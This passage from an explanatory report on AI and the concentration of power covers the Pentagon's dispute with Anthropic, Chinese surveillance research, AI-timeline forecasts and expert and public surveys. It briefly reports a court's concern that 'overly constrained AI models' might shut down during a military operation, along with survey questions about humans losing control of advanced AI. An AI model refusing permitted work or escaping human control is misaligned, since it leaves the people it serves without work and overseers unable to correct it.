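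On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought Hegseth had acted reasonably, because "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on 13 October, arguing that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees to a rehearing, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contractors' work for it.

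Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot". It matches one part of the argument about AI-enabled coups, in which a leader demands a version of the AI without the rules. The government used its legal powers against a supplier that wouldn't drop two of its rules, one of which concerned watching the government's own citizens.

The Pentagon's request also has a more ordinary explanation. Armies don't normally let manufacturers decide how their equipment is used, and asking to use AI for "all lawful purposes" is very different from asking for help with a coup. Someone who worries about the power of AI companies might even side with the Pentagon, since a private company that could veto the decisions of an elected government's army would have considerable power that nobody voted for. But existing law may permit surveillance that was impractical when thousands of people were needed to read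 the messages, so requiring uses to be lawful is a weaker limit than it was.

The checks have partly worked so far. A judge ruled against the president, one appeals judge dissented, and the company the government blacklisted in March made the largest share sale in history in November. A company with less money or fewer other customers might have given in. The dispute would look like an early step towards concentrated power if other suppliers quietly removed their limits to avoid the same treatment, courts came to accept national security as an answer to every complaint, and AI then took over jobs in which an officer or analyst could have refused. If Congress instead wrote limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, those limits would no longer depend on which company won the contract, and the dispute would look temporary.

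### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government control its people predates chatbots. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in China. They collected news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and records of almost three million contracts that Chinese government bodies signed between 2013 and 2019.

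Their first finding is that local authorities bought significantly more facial recognition technology, and more of the high-resolution cameras used with it, in the quarter after unrest broke out in their area.

Finding out whether the purchases worked was harder. Places with the most unrest buy the most facial recognition, so a simple comparison might suggest that cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather in the streets and which officials can't control. Weather that favours protest was followed by less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in areas that had bought little. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest.

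The companies also gained, producing about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before, including products for ordinary commercial customers. Unrest led to contracts, which led to better technology, which seems to have reduced unrest. The theory of disempowerment depends on this kind of loop, and in this case there are data for each part of it.

Other explanations are possible. An authority that buys cameras after a riot may also recruit informers, hire more police or pay off angry people, and any of these could keep the streets quiet in good weather. The researchers counted unrest through news reports, so better censorship would look the same as fewer protests. They accounted for differences in wealth between areas, which addresses one rival explanation but not all of these.

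In China's 2022 protests, surveillance seems to have been better at finding protesters afterwards than at stopping a sudden protest by very large numbers of people with the same grievance. In late November, people in many cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, protested against the government's COVID-19 restrictions despite some of the densest camera networks in the world. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the protests may not have been the main reason. Police later traced and detained some of the protesters.

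In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern for AI from the United States or for other advanced Chinese technologies. Governments that fear unrest evidently think the technology helps, but their purchases don't prove that it does.

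All this suggests that AI can make it harder for people to organise, which makes Acemoglu and Robinson's condition for revolt harder to meet. But the evidence doesn't show that any government has stopped needing people to enforce its orders. China still employs huge numbers of police officers, censors and neighbourhood officials, and AI has mostly made them more effective. If Chinese cities began to cut those jobs while unrest stayed low, rulers would be losing the dependence on enforcers that even the Soviet plotters of 1991 couldn't escape.

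## Surveys and forecasts

AI has not yet replaced most workers, or the police and officials who carry out governments' orders. The claim that it could do so within a decade rests on forecasts, and some earlier forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from the 2022 survey.

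The survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The second date is 69 years after the 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply, although such machines could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. A single date quoted as "what AI researchers expect" therefore depends mostly on which question was chosen.

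Researchers also greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Experts in a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute were more accurate but disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

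Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

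Most forecasters correctly predicted, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or national output. Employers may still need people long after AI passes a test, so a forecaster who underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics might still be right about how slowly society changes.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known forecast of rapid AI progress. In it, AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

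### When AI could do most of the work

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones. A company reaches the first, a "superhuman AI researcher", when it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

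All of them think the first milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount. They give the second milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the first milestone soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their main reason was a study in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7). Even the most aggressive version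 of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

Such a speed-up could be the start of an intelligence explosion, but the estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. With 1.4 as the starting point, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check which figure is right.

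METR later found signs of acceleration at OpenAI too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) looked at how well 13 of OpenAI's models predicted text they had not seen. The models' error score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If so, the sudden improvement could have a less dramatic explanation: two years of delayed work took effect at once, which wouldn't happen again next year. Two broader measures of AI ability also show no such break in the trend. METR's researchers suggest that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, though this is only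 a hypothesis so far, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects advanced AI to arrive later than Kokotajlo does. In a discussion between the two published on 27 November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that it could. He gives full automation a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

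| Forecast | What AI could do | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Virtually all tasks, better than top experts | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Better than any expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
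| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

The 2023 answers deserve little weight now because AI has already exceeded many of the expectations behind them. Erdil's forecast of an even chance by 2040 is more useful as a cautious estimate. It implies a somewhat lower chance by the end of 2036, ten years from now. The AI Futures Project's figures imply a much higher chance by then. If both forecasts are given weight, AI seems more likely than not to be able to do nearly all office work within ten years. The chance that it will be able to do nearly all work, including nursing and roofing, is perhaps about even. Robots are still far from able to do such physical jobs. Erdil expects them to manage simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed in 2027.

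Several other people brought their dates forward in November. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that many people were reacting to the same METR report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had changed their minds independently, because an error in that report would mislead everyone who relied on it.

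The AI Futures Project's own calculations have the same problem. It used several methods, which mostly gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but some depend on METR's estimate and others on Anthropic's figures about its own work. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than if each method used separate evidence.

The project's dates also change quickly. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but someone planning for the next decade should expect these dates to change again, possibly to later ones.

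### What experts worry about

Researchers in the 2023 survey also rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. Two were closely related to this report's question. One was that "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population" (quoted in TIME, 2024), and the other was that AI worsens economic inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain people. The table gives the share of researchers who thought each development deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

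| Development | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A larger share were seriously concerned about rulers and inequality.

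That doesn't show that they considered concentrated power more likely than extinction, because concern is not a measure of probability. Someone could be extremely concerned about a 2% chance of extinction and only mildly concerned about a near-certain rise in inequality. Both developments can also fall far short of making most people permanently subordinate. Governments already use AI to watch their populations, and inequality could get worse without anyone losing the vote.

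The extinction questions have the opposite problem, because they combine two outcomes, human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second should include machines ruling over surviving humans, but it probably excludes a few people ruling everyone else, since the rulers would belong to the species too. So the survey has no probability to compare with nonplus's 23% for rule by fewer than 25 people.

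Small changes in wording also changed the answers. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that "future AI advances" would cause such an outcome, but a 10% chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Describing a particular way for a disaster to happen can make it easier to imagine, and people may then give it a higher probability.

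Surveys that ask people to name their own worries get very different results from surveys that ask about a specific danger. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey that asked researchers open questions instead of giving them a list of disasters to rate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These results are compatible because many people agree that a danger is serious when somebody mentions it but wouldn't have brought it up themselves.

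Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in AI Impacts' survey and later regretted it, objects that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen or what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is still important to know whether most researchers take the risk seriously (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Grace is right that such a survey can measure how common a worry is. Van Erven's objection applies when people treat the median answer as a measured risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from records of many past fires, but no such records exist for civilisations that built superintelligent AI.

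AI researchers, like the heads of AI companies, have no special authority on whether voters could still restrain the owners of AI. Many researchers also haven't studied the arguments about machines seeking power. Only 21% of those in the 2025 survey had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal.

In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, in which foreign policy experts predicted how AI would affect the world order in 2035. They disagreed about almost everything, but nearly all agreed that governments were failing to keep up and that AI companies were already gaining power relative to the public sector. Their answers are better evidence about power than a survey of programmers. But companies could gain a good deal of power over governments without making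 most people subordinate.

In September, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reported that most of the national security professionals it surveyed thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The survey had 111 respondents, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey. "Catastrophe" could also mean many things besides a concentration of power.

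Estimates of danger partly depend on estimates of timing. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis of OpenAI's models, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that people's opinions about the dangers of AI are closely tied to how much they think it will accelerate research. If so, a high estimate of danger and an early date for advanced AI may both come from the assumption that AI will greatly accelerate research, and shouldn't count as separate warnings.

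### What the public expects

The American public is less confident than AI experts about gaining from AI. In Pew Research Center surveys published in April 2025, 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Only 15% of the experts expected it to harm them, compared with 43% of the public. But more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The experts may know more about what AI can do, but many of them earn their living from it, so both groups could be right about their own prospects.

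Pew also asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Americans were almost evenly divided about their own government, while about nine in ten Indians trusted theirs. People who trust a government to regulate AI might not trust it with AI that could replace its soldiers and taxpayers, which the question didn't cover.

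By 2026, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls used different wording, so the 22-point gap doesn't show a change of opinion. A September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development without halting it. They were optimistic about AI's contribution to science but worried about jobs.

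Many AI researchers now agree with the public that AI development should slow down. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These researchers may have had quite different dangers in mind.

Polls are useful mainly as evidence of whether people would object to losing power while they still had leverage. They can't reveal whether AI will make most people powerless, because the public has no better view of the future than forecasters do. American polls are fairly encouraging about the chance of objection, since majorities were already worried about AI when most people still had jobs. But worry doesn't always affect policy. The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, and Donald Trump told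 reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Governments often ignore what majorities tell pollsters, especially when voters care more about other issues, so the administration's position is weak evidence that Americans have already lost influence. The evidence would be stronger if most voters made AI their main concern at several elections and policy still didn't change.
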